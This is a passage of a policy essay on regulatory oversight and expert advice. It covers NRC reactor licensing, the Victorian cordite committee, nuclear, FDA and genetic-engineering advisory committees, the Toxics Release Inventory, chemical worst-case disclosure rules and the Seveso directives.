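The NRC quotes shorter times because it counts from the formal start of its review. By that measure, Clinch River took 14 months, four fewer than scheduled, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The comparison with Vogtle makes the newer reviews look faster because Vogtle's owners got a licence to build and run the reactors, while the other three applicants must each go through a second review.

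The NRC recovers most of its budget from the firms it regulates, and in the early 2020s it charged roughly $300 for each hour its staff spent on an application. The fees are usually much smaller than the applicant's own costs. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said in 2020 that it had spent over $500 million preparing its application for design approval. Some of that must have paid for engineering it needed anyway.

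Delay can cost more than either, but licensing is only one cause of delay. The two Vogtle reactors had their licences before the main construction began, yet they opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion. Kemmerer's permit came five months ahead of the NRC's original timetable, but the plant is three years behind its original target. Dow, the chemical company behind Long Mott, now has its permit, but World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the company has not decided whether to build.

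The safety gained from this money is much harder to estimate. No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979. Strict licensing may explain this, but so may better training, the industry's own inspections and improved equipment, which were introduced over the same years. Comparisons with other countries don't help much either, because severe accidents are too rare for differences in national rates to mean much.

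The Fukushima disaster in Japan gives some evidence that a licence's value depends on the government enforcing safety rules. A private, licensed company ran the plant, which an earthquake and tsunami overwhelmed in 2011. Nilsen reports that courts later blamed collusion between the company and the government, which had in effect let the company police itself after inspectors found safety problems.

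### The 2025 order

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of the far fewer authorised since have entered commercial operation. The order attributes this slowdown to the Commission, which it says tries to remove "the most remote risks" without weighing the harm of having less nuclear power, and earns more in fees the longer a review lasts.

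The order told the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months and to include these deadlines:

- at most 18 months to decide an application to build and operate a new reactor
- at most one year to decide whether an existing reactor may continue operating

The deadlines are extended only if the applicant causes the delay. To enforce them, the order caps the hourly fees that the agency can collect for each review. A slow review used to bring in more money, but under a cap the agency must pay for the extra hours itself. This gives managers a reason to finish on time, but it also makes it expensive for the agency to discover a safety problem late in a review.

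The history only partly supports the order's diagnosis. As late as 2018 the NRC approved a large reactor at Turkey Point in Florida, which its owner has not built. An opinion piece, Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), supports faster reviews but notes that most of the applications the agency prepared for in 2007 came to nothing. High construction costs and cheap natural gas also held back nuclear power. The order's claim that regulators rarely count the harm from not building nuclear power stations is better supported, since the fuels used instead also pollute.

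It also tells the NRC to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer. The order says this model lacks a sound scientific basis. The US National Academies concluded in 2006 that the evidence was consistent with the model, though effects at very low doses are difficult to measure.

### Faster permits and unanswered questions

The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026, at Kemmerer, Clinch River and Long Mott. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, told Nuclear News that finishing the Kemmerer review early showed the agency had become more efficient without lowering its safety standards. Ho Nieh, the NRC chairman, says the agency can do rigorous reviews on predictable timetables.

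Critics say the NRC saved time by postponing the hardest questions. Conventional reactors have a containment, a sealed building meant to hold in radioactive material if the core melts. Kemmerer will instead rely on what TerraPower calls "functional" containment. Edwin Lyman, nuclear safety director at the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes the NRC staff in *NRC's Rushed Approval of Bill Gates' Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025) as saying they "did not come to a final determination" on whether this was adequate, because the design was still preliminary. Lyman argues that adding a containment building would be impractical once construction has begun.

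Long Mott's fuel particles have coatings meant to trap radioactive material even at very high temperatures. World Nuclear News, an industry news service, says this should allow an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with about 16 kilometres for a conventional plant. But Lyman (2026) says in *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign* that nobody has demonstrated that the fuel can trap this material in severe accidents.

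The usual defence of a construction permit is that the company builds at its own risk and the NRC can still refuse to let the plant operate. That depends on the NRC being willing to reject a finished plant, and Kemmerer will cost about $10 billion. The 2025 order makes this harder by directing the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes after construction starts. If the NRC leaves a question until the operating licence review and then limits its own power to act on the answer, the operating licence protects the public much less than it appears to. It is not yet clear how the NRC will handle this, because none of the three plants has an operating licence.

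GAO's *Nuclear Power* also found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the most experienced people were leaving and that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Freedom Bunker quotes the GAO as saying that most of the people it interviewed were not worried about safety or timely reviews, and adds that the NRC dismissed only four employees. It also notes that the agency had about 4,000 staff in 2010 and still took nearly four years to review Vogtle. That example shows that a large staff does not guarantee a quick review, but it is little evidence of whether a smaller staff can do a thorough one.

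The NRC may also inspect plants less. In March 2026 Nilsen reported an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, and hours spent on emergency preparedness by 56%. The resident inspectors would stay. Jeremy Groom, who was then running the NRC's reactor office, defended the cut by saying that inspections of mature programmes turned up few problems. That could mean that companies no longer need checking, or that they are careful because they expect a check. One NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed, but the employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident.

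The deepest disagreement is about the NRC's independence, which was the purpose of the 1974 split. A 2024 law had already required the NRC not to "unnecessarily limit" the benefits of nuclear energy. The 2025 order went further and said that the agency's mission includes facilitating nuclear power. White House budget officials can now review its safety rules. In June 2025 Trump fired a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, after Hanson spoke about the importance of independence. According to ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear*, no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. ProPublica also obtained records of a meeting at which Seth Cohen, now the Energy Department's chief lawyer for nuclear policy, told officials to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

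The Energy Department took over the AEC's job of promoting reactors and is paying up to $2 billion towards Kemmerer. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets applicants reuse safety analysis and test data from the Energy and Defense Departments' demonstration reactors. Nieh had told senators that the NRC would not repeat such tests but would check the data against its own requirements. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports objections that some of the data could be classified and that the departments accept different levels of risk. Repeating a sound experiment would waste money, and the rule leaves the NRC's safety standards unchanged. But NRC staff will need enough time and expertise to spot unsound experiments, and enough independence to reject data from a department that wants the reactor built.

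## Who decides the technical questions?

The NRC consults outside specialists as well as its own staff when it judges reactors, as the British War Office once did about explosives and the FDA still does about drugs. How useful their advice is depends on the rules about which questions they receive, who sits among them, whether they may read a firm's secrets, and whether the government must publish their answer or follow it. Even excellent specialists are of little use if they may not examine the right thing, as happened in 1935, when the League's budget experts could examine only government spending.

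### Nobel's samples

In 1886 the French army introduced a rifle that fired smokeless powder, which was more powerful than gunpowder and did not give away a soldier's position. Other governments hurried to find their own. In July 1888 the British War Office appointed an Explosives Committee for three years. Hansard for 11 May 1888 lists its three members, all chemists. Sir Frederick Abel worked for the War Office, James Dewar was a professor at Cambridge, and Dr Dupré advised the Home Office on explosives.

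No statute governed the committee. Its instructions, which appear in Hansard for 21 August 1893, were to consider whatever the Commander-in-Chief referred to it. In practice, the War Office sent it every explosive that anyone submitted. Eight were already waiting when it was formed, and eight more arrived before the following April.

One of the powders the committee tested was ballistite, a smokeless powder patented by Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite. According to Bergman's *The Technological Need* (2022), the committee fired samples in an army rifle, sometimes with Nobel present, and he adjusted the powder until it met the ballistic requirements in early January 1889. But ballistite contained camphor, which evaporated in hot storage, so the ammunition might have performed differently after months in a warship. Nobel promised to solve the problem, but a committee member who visited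 his laboratory in France reported in late March that the formula was still changing and still contained 6% camphor.

On 2 April Abel and Dewar applied for a British patent on a powder of their own. It combined nitroglycerine and nitrocellulose, as Nobel's did, but left out the camphor. They called it cordite because the process squeezed it into cords.

They assigned their British patents to the War Secretary and took no royalties. That summer they also patented cordite abroad, expecting royalties, and transferred those rights to a foreign manufacturer. According to Hansard for 17 August 1893, they did not ask the War Office for consent beforehand, and the War Office had no record of being told about the transfer before March 1891. An admiral who defended Abel in the Commons said that Abel had received verbal permission in April 1889. Abel put the return from the foreign patents at only £828.

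In 1890 the committee, with Abel presiding, ran competitive trials of several inventors' powders against cordite. The army preferred cordite, and the government adopted it in 1893. Henry Campbell-Bannerman, by then War Secretary, told the Commons that the committee had carried out the trials and reported the results but "were not the judges". Three days later he added that the military authorities had seen no need to investigate any explosive except cordite further (Hansard, 24 August 1893). The committee's advice was not binding, but nobody rechecked its findings on the rival powders, so for Nobel and the other inventors its report in effect settled the matter. Other speakers said in September that army officers had run the trials without the chemists, but Campbell-Bannerman's written answer was more specific and is probably the better evidence.

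### The conflict of interest

The committee expected to be accused of bias. At its first meeting, in August 1888, it drew up a memorandum that treated the invention of new explosives as its most valuable work. The members accepted that they would "unavoidably come under the stigma of not being impartial judges" and must learn to be indifferent to it, according to a passage quoted in Hansard's report of the debate on 11 September 1893. They also proposed that officials should be free to take out foreign patents at their own expense. The War Office never officially replied. According to Hansard for 28 August 1893, officials wrote so many notes on the memorandum, raising so many other questions, that they lost sight of the memorandum itself.

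In the early 1870s the Treasury had told departments that no official should judge an invention if his own interests might conflict with someone else's. Robert Hanbury, the Conservative MP who pursued the cordite affair, believed that Abel's conduct had helped prompt this rule. Abel had patented an improvement to gun-cotton in 1865, while he was testing explosives for the government, and drew royalties from a factory at Stowmarket that used it. In 1869, Hanbury said, Abel advised a magistrate to refuse a licence for making Schultze powder, a competing product, on the grounds that it was dangerous. Two years later about ten tons of gun-cotton blew up at Stowmarket and killed some 30 people. The episode shows how a specialist with a stake in one product can use a licensing system to keep out another, even if his warnings are sincere.

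Officials withdrew the Treasury rule in 1885, after a new patent law, so it no longer applied when the War Office appointed the committee. Edward Stanhope, who had been War Secretary at the time, gave two reasons for letting officials take out patents. He said that an official who could not patent an invention would get a friend to do it, and that an outsider might patent the same idea and charge the government for using it. Both are reasons for the state to own such patents, but neither explains why the officials who took them out should also test competing inventions.

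Nobel's company sued over the British manufacture of cordite. It lost in 1894 and lost two appeals, the last in the House of Lords in 1895. Nobel's patent specified soluble nitrocellulose, and cordite used an insoluble kind. The Court of Appeal held that judges must interpret a patent by its own words and not in the light of the alleged infringement, according to a summary of *Nobel's Explosive Co Ltd v Anderson*. The courts therefore decided what Nobel's patent covered, but not whether the committee had treated him fairly. Abel and Dewar had not specified insoluble nitrocellulose until July 1889, and Bergman suggests they may have stressed the difference because they expected a lawsuit.

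Bergman nevertheless argues that their main motive for rejecting ballistite was technical. Nobel had removed the camphor himself by July 1889, and he said at the trial that other governments had asked him to. This is persuasive evidence of a technical motive, but it does little to justify the committee's role, because an inventor who has shown his samples to a competitor cannot know whether the competitor rejected them on merit. The War Office had not warned inventors that the committee might improve on their work and patent the result, and Campbell-Bannerman thought no special notice was necessary. Hanbury told the Commons that some inventors were now afraid to bring their ideas to the government. If that was true, the army was losing information it had set up the committee to collect.

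The War Office gave its next committee on explosives, under Lord Rayleigh, stricter terms. Hansard's *Explosives committee patents taken out* reports that two of its members also took out patents, but with the minister's authority, and that they assigned them to the state and refused any payment. The minister said the committee took great care not to appropriate what inventors told it. The patent arrangement removed the personal profit, although members could still prefer their own discoveries to other people's.

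### Compulsory advice on reactors

The War Office could choose what to ask its chemists, but American nuclear regulators lost that freedom after a dispute about a reactor near Detroit. In 1956 the AEC's panel of safety advisers reviewed plans for the reactor, Enrico Fermi 1, an experimental type cooled by liquid sodium. The panel reported that there was not enough information to be sure it could run on that site without endangering the public. The AEC gave the company a construction permit anyway and at first refused to publish the report.

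Congress responded in 1957 by making the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a statutory body. The law required the committee to review applications to build power reactors and the AEC to publish the committee's reports. The permit survived a challenge in the Supreme Court. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the finished reactor and some of the fuel melted, but no one outside the plant was harmed. The advisers had complained of missing evidence and had not predicted that particular fault, so the accident does not prove them right. But their advice had not changed the decision, and the public learned of it only because members of Congress objected to the secrecy.

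The opinion of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards still does not bind the NRC. The committee exerts influence by hearing from the company and the NRC staff, writing a letter with its conclusions, and later discussing whether the staff's written reply is good enough. Its *Summary Report* (2025) on the July meeting describes two such replies. The members took no further action over TerraPower's method for sizing an emergency zone, but they decided to return to a dispute about another company's reactor, which would rely partly on its natural tendency to slow down as it heats up.

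At the same meeting they considered how X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactor, calculates how much radioactive material could escape in an accident. They advised the staff to issue its evaluation because the plan was reasonable at the concept stage. They also warned that the method would be hard to validate and that some of its models did not adequately describe the reactor's type of uranium fuel, and they suggested relying more directly on that fuel's failure rates in tests. This advice is public, so anyone studying whether coated fuel can replace a containment building can read it, and X-energy will have to address the listed gaps in later applications.

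The committee has nine members, according to its executive director in *Request to Solicit for the Appointment of a New Member* (Bailey, 2026), and the law allows up to 15. The NRC looks for distinguished engineers and scientists with a balance of views, and they need a security clearance. Candidates may have financial ties to the nuclear industry, within limits set by conflict-of-interest rules. Banning all such ties would exclude many of the people who know how reactors work.

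### The narrowing of 2025

The 2025 executive order told the NRC to cut the reactor committee's personnel and functions to the minimum that the law requires. The NRC decided that this minimum was reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards, according to its web page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. The committee may no longer start reviews on its own initiative, and it now examines safety research, licence amendments and licence renewals only when the commissioners direct it to.

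The committee dropped five planned reviews of licence renewals, including one for the Diablo Canyon plant in California, along with technical work on flooding and fibre-optic equipment. It also shortened its review of the Kemmerer reactor from seven meetings to three to keep up with the staff's schedule. The committee therefore no longer automatically reviews renewals for the ageing plants that make up most of the industry.

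Government Executive (2025) reports Edwin Lyman's objection that the committee had just expanded its expertise to deal with new designs. In July 2025, Lyman also told the committee that the public had been able to follow its discussions of draft safety rules for 50 years. By then, the committee's executive director was rewriting its procedures so that staff could discuss draft rules with members in closed sessions.

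A bill in Congress would go further. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), the committee could suggest reviewing an application but could begin a review only if the commissioners specifically asked. Its reports would remain public unless they contained classified information. The bill's sponsor, Diana Harshbarger, argues that the committee should concentrate on applications with real safety significance instead of treating every one alike (Harshbarger's office, *Harshbarger Introduces Bill to Refocus Nuclear Safety Reviews on Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez replied that the committee should not be limited to speaking when the NRC asks it to (American Nuclear Society, *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills*, 2026). Of the six nuclear bills before the subcommittee that day, this one caused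 the sharpest split, according to Scott Peters's office's *House subcommittee advances six nuclear bills to streamline NRC licensing*. In September 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee sent the bill to the full House (Harshbarger's office).

Harshbarger has a point about routine work, since a tenth copy of an approved design hardly needs the same scrutiny as the first. But the committee can already choose what to review closely. At its July 2025 meeting, it relied on individual members to say which of seven technical reports deserved its attention, and it decided that two of X-energy's other reports did not need a letter. The bill would give that choice to the agency under review. The AEC hid a report in 1956, but under the bill, commissioners who expected an awkward letter about a reactor could keep it from being written by not asking for one.

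### How often the FDA takes the advice

Advice on drugs is easier to study because the advisers vote. The FDA can call a meeting of outside doctors, statisticians and other specialists when it is unsure about a medicine. They hear from the company, the agency's reviewers and the public, then answer set questions. The vote is public but does not bind the agency. Since 2007 the law has required the FDA to refer any drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or explain in its decision letter why it did not. This duty is weaker than the one Congress placed on nuclear regulators.

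*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examines 409 meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched the committees' votes 88% of the time. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* gives a similar figure, 85%, for 88 meetings about approvals and safety measures.

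The advisers favoured keeping or putting a product on the market at 61 of the 88 meetings, so an agency that ignored them and always said yes would have matched their recommendation 69% of the time. The actual rate of agreement is clearly higher, but it is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds, because advisers and officials who read the same trial results will often agree without either persuading the other.

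The FDA sometimes approves drugs that its advisers voted against. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* reports that, in the Daval study, the agency agreed most often with positive votes and approved more drugs than its advisers recommended. When it approved a drug after a negative vote, it usually did not bring the advisers back first. The best-known case is the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. In November 2020, ten of eleven advisers voted against treating its main trial as adequate evidence that it worked, and the other was uncertain. Seven months later, the FDA approved it through a faster procedure that it had not asked them about, and three members of the advisory committee then resigned. The vote could not prevent the approval, but because it was public, doctors and insurers knew what the advisers had thought of the evidence.

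The FDA also has some control over who votes. It adds temporary members for particular meetings, often because the permanent members lack some expertise, and these temporary members cast half of the votes at the 88 meetings. The FDA could use them to pack a committee. The majority view among temporary members matched the FDA's eventual action at 87.5% of meetings, against 80.7% for permanent members, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Even a larger gap would not show that the FDA packs committees, because temporary members might agree with it more often because they know more about the disease.

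The FDA has asked for advice less often over time. The study of temporary members counted 24 meetings in 2018 and only eight in 2020, during the pandemic. (Its table gives 35 for 2021, but its total of 88 implies only 15.) In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency wanted to move away from committee meetings on individual drugs. That year the agency also held discussions with panels of experts it had chosen itself, on subjects such as talc and the use of antidepressants in pregnancy. An agency that picks its advisers for a single event can get expert opinions quickly, but outsiders have less reason to think that those experts would have told it something unwelcome.

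### Genetic engineering and commercial secrets

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that the technique might give a harmless laboratory microbe a gene that caused disease. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to its likely danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had already set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to work out the details, and it first met the day after the conference closed.

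The NIH could enforce its 1976 rules on recombinant DNA research by withdrawing grants, so a university that took its money for this work had to obey them, while a company that took none could ignore them. Congress considered extending the rules to everyone. A. R. Whale, in his *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute* (1977), explained one reason firms were worried. They would have to hand over a research plan before doing the experiment, and so before they knew whether it contained anything they could patent. If the plan became public, they would have only a year to apply for an American patent and would lose the chance to get one in many other countries. Whale added that universities had almost the same interest in secrecy as companies, a point people often misunderstood.

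After the bills failed, the NIH added a voluntary scheme to its rules in 1980, under which companies could submit projects and the committee would discuss their secrets in closed meetings. The drug company Eli Lilly went to the committee when it wanted to grow insulin-producing bacteria in batches above the ten-litre limit. Companies had practical reasons to take part, since approval could reassure investors and neighbours, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, where several laboratories worked, had already made the NIH rules binding on everyone in the city. But the NIH had no penalty for companies that stayed away or ignored the advice, and it could not know how many did.

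Britain set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group in 1976 to examine laboratories' proposals, assess the hazards and recommend precautions (Hansard's *Genetic manipulation advisory group*). Submitting proposals was voluntary at first, and drug companies were reluctant to submit theirs. A minister told Parliament that the group had discussed this with Beecham, Glaxo, ICI, Pfizer, Searle and Wellcome (Hansard's *Genetic engineering and manipulation*).

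Its solution, adopted in December 1977 for a six-month trial, was to show commercially sensitive proposals to only some of its members. According to Hansard for 20 January 1978, the chairman first had to agree that a proposal deserved special treatment. Only members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a declaration of confidentiality could then see it. Under this rule, Abel could not have examined Nobel's powder while working on a powder of his own.

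The group also included four nominees of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, whose members worked in the laboratories. When the scheme began, MPs asked why the chairman had "banned" them. The minister answered that the procedure applied to every member. Hansard's *Genetic manipulation* records that three of the four had signed by the meeting of 16 February and joined the discussion of the confidential proposals. Signing was presumably difficult for the nominees because they could learn of a risk to laboratory staff and be unable to warn them about the details. Leo Abse, a Labour MP, had the opposite worry and asked how many members of the confidentiality subcommittee worked for drug and chemical firms. Outside experts who review unreleased AI models today must accept similar limits on what they can repeat.

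This arrangement gave firms less protection than a trade-secret exemption, which would have let them keep the process from the group entirely. It also gave the group a full view of the work before it began, which the inspectors proposed at Geneva in 1935 would not have had. In August 1978 the government required public and private laboratories to notify the group and HSE of such experiments. Firms could no longer choose whether to report, but by then they had helped shape a procedure for protecting what they reported.

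Both countries could relax the precautions as evidence came in. In one American experiment, scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH loosened its rules several times on its committee's advice without going back to Congress. In Britain, according to Hansard, a minister said in 1984 that experts increasingly thought the physical hazards were real but smaller than they had feared, and that industry's move to large-scale production called for different arrangements. That year a new committee advising the safety authorities replaced the group. Many of the scientists who gave this advice stood to benefit from looser rules, as Abel had from the rejection of other people's powders. Unlike Abel, they published their experiments, so a biologist with no stake could repeat them.

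## Does publishing reports make firms safer?

Since the late 1980s the United States has published firms' estimates of the chemicals they release, in the hope that they will pollute less, although hardly anyone outside a chemical plant can check its figures. Chemical makers also report in confidence, through their governments, to an international inspectorate that guards against chemical weapons, so the industry offers evidence on both public and confidential reporting.

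### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. One provision requires certain firms to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but the Act does not limit those releases. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory.

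Suppose Tarnside's Nevada plant cleans its equipment with toluene, a listed solvent. It must file a report if it belongs to a covered industry, has at least ten full-time employees and uses more than a threshold amount in the year. The threshold is 25,000, 10,000 or 100 pounds, depending on the chemical and what the plant does with it, according to *From US EPA* (2024) by Lion Technology, a training firm. For a cleaning solvent it is 10,000 pounds. Tarnside would report how many pounds it released into the air, water and ground, how much it sent elsewhere for disposal, and how much it recycled or destroyed. It can use its purchase records to make a reasonable estimate of what evaporated, without installing instruments.

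The EPA then publishes the figures under the plant's name and address. A firm that can justify a trade-secret claim may withhold the name of a chemical, but it still has to report the amount.

The EPA (2025) received reports for 2024 from more than 21,000 sites. For 2022, plants reported on 522 of the 827 listed chemicals, according to E&E News' *EPA touts 21% drop in toxics emissions since 2013*. They treated, recycled or burned for energy 88% of their almost 32 billion pounds of waste and released the rest.

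### Why a fall in reported releases proves little

Between 1988 and 1999 the releases that plants reported fell by about 40%, and the EPA gave much of the credit to publication. The best early evidence that people paid attention to the figures came from the stock market. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined how share prices moved when the EPA released the first figures in June 1989. It used an event study, which predicts how each company's shares would have moved that day given the market as a whole, and treats the difference between the predicted and actual movement as the effect of the news. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in value that day, and journalists were more likely to write about those with higher figures.

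That is a small loss for a large company, and it shows only that the figures surprised investors. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) finds that the market responded differently in each of three highly polluting industries.

A manager who dislikes a falling share price has as much reason to cut the reported number as to cut pollution. Say Tarnside uses 10,400 pounds of toluene one year, of which 6,000 escape. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and 5,700 escape. It is now under the filing threshold, so its entry drops from 6,000 pounds to nothing, although its pollution fell by only 5%. It could get a similar result by switching to an unlisted solvent, whether or not that solvent is safer. The national total also falls when a plant closes or loses orders, even if no one has taken more care.

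Some of the fall would have happened anyway. Nobody kept a national record of toxic releases before the inventory, so it is hard to know whether they were already declining. Other pollution laws also became stricter over the same years. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui matched the releases of oil refineries with Census data on the same plants and used differences between states' regulations to separate the causes. The results suggest that part of the reduction was a side effect of limits on other pollutants. For example, equipment that stops a refinery's vapours from forming smog also catches some of its benzene. Publication may still have contributed indirectly if the figures helped regulators decide what to limit.

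The reports themselves may also be wrong. De Marchi and Hamilton (*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, 2006) compared the air releases that plants reported with readings from EPA monitors, and some large reported drops did not appear in the readings. They also tested both sets of figures against Benford's law, a pattern found in many collections of natural measurements, in which about 30% of figures begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. For lead and nitric acid, the monitor readings fitted this pattern and the plants' reports did not. Careless rounding could produce the same mismatch as dishonesty, and the monitors also pick up pollution from sources that do not report. Even so, the inventory is not a reliable substitute for measurements.

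Smith's figures for the Victorian alkali works were better evidence in this respect, because his inspectors tested the gas at each works. His comparison also covered only one pollutant, whereas the inventory's headline total adds pounds of chemicals that differ greatly in toxicity.

The total no longer falls every year. *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term* (Borst, 2025) reports that plants released 3.35 billion pounds in 2023, about 10% more than in 2021 but 21% less than a decade earlier. The recent rise is as hard to interpret as the earlier fall, since factories were recovering from the pandemic. The EPA also revises past years as corrections come in, and it warns in its notes on the *2024 TRI Preliminary Dataset* that a site may handle a toxic chemical in amounts below the reporting threshold.

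### Who reads the figures

Published figures put pressure on a polluter only if someone brings them to people's attention. *Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012) combined reports from 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009 with data on the location and content of newspapers. Plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions and polluted less. Campa argues that firms cut emissions in advance because they fear coverage. Places with several newspapers probably also have wealthier residents and more active councils, so newspapers may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits Hamilton's, and it suggests that publishing reports has less effect where local papers close.

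People who live near a plant may react in a less useful way. In 1998 the EPA extended the inventory to several heavily polluting industries, whose first figures appeared in 2000. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland compared house sales near the newly listed plants with sales farther away, before and after the figures were published. Prices fell only within half a mile of the largest polluters, those reporting more than 100 tons. The plants were already there, so buyers were reacting to the information. An environmental campaigner quoted in the paper said that people already knew about the pollution but not its extent.

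That is good evidence that people learned something from the figures, but not that anyone became safer, because the loss fell on homeowners, who had done nothing wrong. A household that sells at a lower price and moves away protects itself, but the family that buys the house breathes the same air.

### The dispute over worst cases

A second American law produced reports that proved too alarming to post online. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 led the EPA to require a risk management plan from any plant holding large amounts of very dangerous chemicals. Each plan describes a worst case and a milder, more likely accident. For the worst case, the owner of a plant with a big chlorine tank assumes that the tank empties in ten minutes in a light wind, then estimates how far the gas could travel while still dangerous and how many people live within that distance.

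The EPA intended to post the plans on the Internet. For nearly a year the FBI, the CIA, fire chiefs and members of Congress objected that the casualty figures would help terrorists, and in November 1998 the agency decided not to post them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Won't Post Chemical Casualty Data on Internet*. In a letter to Congress, the agency acknowledged that plants might be targets even without the figures online.

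That did not settle the matter, because government lawyers had advised that the freedom-of-information law required the EPA to give the complete plans to anyone who asked. A private website could then publish them. The FBI described this problem to the Senate in March 1999. It had already suggested distributing the plans on a CD-ROM with the names of the plants removed, which would have helped researchers but not families who wanted to know about a nearby plant. Right-to-know campaigners thought the government should be making firms reduce the danger, for example by using less dangerous chemicals, instead of hiding it.

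In June 1999 the Senate voted unanimously to delay electronic publication of scenarios from 66,000 plants by one year, according to Fire Engineering's *Senate passes bill that would delay access to information on chemical plants*. The *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) became law in August. It also exempted propane sellers from filing. During the delay, most plants had to hold a public meeting to explain their hazards to local people.

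The EPA and Department of Justice proposed permanent rules in April 2000 and finished them that summer. Anyone can go to a federal reading room, show identification and read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, plus any near their home or workplace. They may take notes but not make copies. The rest of each plan, including the plant's accident record, remained public.

The rule is sensible for neighbours, who need the scenario for only one plant. A terrorist choosing a target would benefit most from a national list of plants ranked by potential casualties. A journalist would also want that list, to ask why the worst plants were still storing so much chlorine. The uniform format helps both by making the figures easy to compare. Congress gave up most of the public pressure on firms in order to keep the list from attackers.

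Secrecy made it harder to rank the plants but did not make them harder to attack, and the government was slower to deal with that danger. The Justice Department also had to study security at the plants, but it missed the August 2000 deadline for its first report, blaming a lack of money, according to the Center for Effective Government's *A Plan of Mismanagement of Information*.

### What Europe tells the neighbours

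European law concentrates on telling people what to do in an accident. The Seveso directives are named after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. The third and current directive applied to 11,059 sites in 2022, according to the European Commission's *Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). Each site must publish its name, location, activity, hazardous substances and the date of its last inspection. The sites with the largest quantities of these substances, about 43% of the total, must also publish a summary of the possible accidents, the safety measures and the emergency plan.

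For these larger sites, governments must also regularly send safety instructions to everyone an accident could affect. People who know whether to shelter indoors or leave can act within minutes, without having to persuade a firm, a court or a newspaper. Residents can also request the full safety report, though European Union rules let officials supply an amended version if parts are confidential.

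By 2022 the people concerned were receiving these instructions at 96% of the larger sites, up from 91% in the previous period. But governments had not tested 21% of the emergency plans in the past three years, mostly because of the pandemic, so some households had instructions based on plans that had not been tested recently.

This system uses publication in addition to inspection. Between 2019 and 2022, officials inspected about 65% of the larger sites at least once a year, down from 69%, and based the frequency of visits to the others on the hazard. They inspected 86% of the smaller sites at least every three years, up from 65%. Nine countries barred a total of 67 sites from operating because the sites' precautions were seriously deficient.

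The Commission cites the accident record as evidence that the directive works. It reports that major accidents averaged fewer than 30 a year from 2005 to 2022, falling to 22 a year in the last four years. The lower figure seems to count all 87 events in the database for those years, of which 24 were near misses and only 62 met the definition of a major accident. Governments can also take two years to publish a report, so the count may rise. More importantly, there is no comparable group of sites outside the directive against which to judge its effect.

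An earlier European Commission report contains a more useful comparison. It found no evidence that a few countries that had fallen behind on public information, inspections and emergency plans had more major accidents as a result. Those duties may have mattered less than their supporters believed, but with about 30 accidents a year across the Union, a real difference between a few countries could easily go unnoticed.

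### Declaring chemicals in confidence

In 1932 the Disarmament Conference at Geneva asked a committee of experts from ten countries whether inspectors could visit chemical factories and publish details of their products, stocks and capacity, to prevent preparations for gas warfare. The committee answered in its *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (League of Nations, 1932) that this was "conceivable in theory, but impossible in practice".

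The committee reasoned that a factory could quickly make mustard gas from thiodiglycol and other materials that were easy to buy, so watching the finished weapon would achieve little. Inspectors would have to follow nearly every operation in nearly the whole chemical industry. Some countries already had a similar system for taxing products such as salt and alcohol. It worked well, but it covered few products and needed officials who lived in the factories or could enter at any moment. Extending it would destroy commercial secrecy. A determined government could still hide its capacity by storing spare parts, and once war began, any country with a chemical industry could convert it to make weapons. The committee's most practical suggestion was to require government permission to make poisons with no peaceful use.

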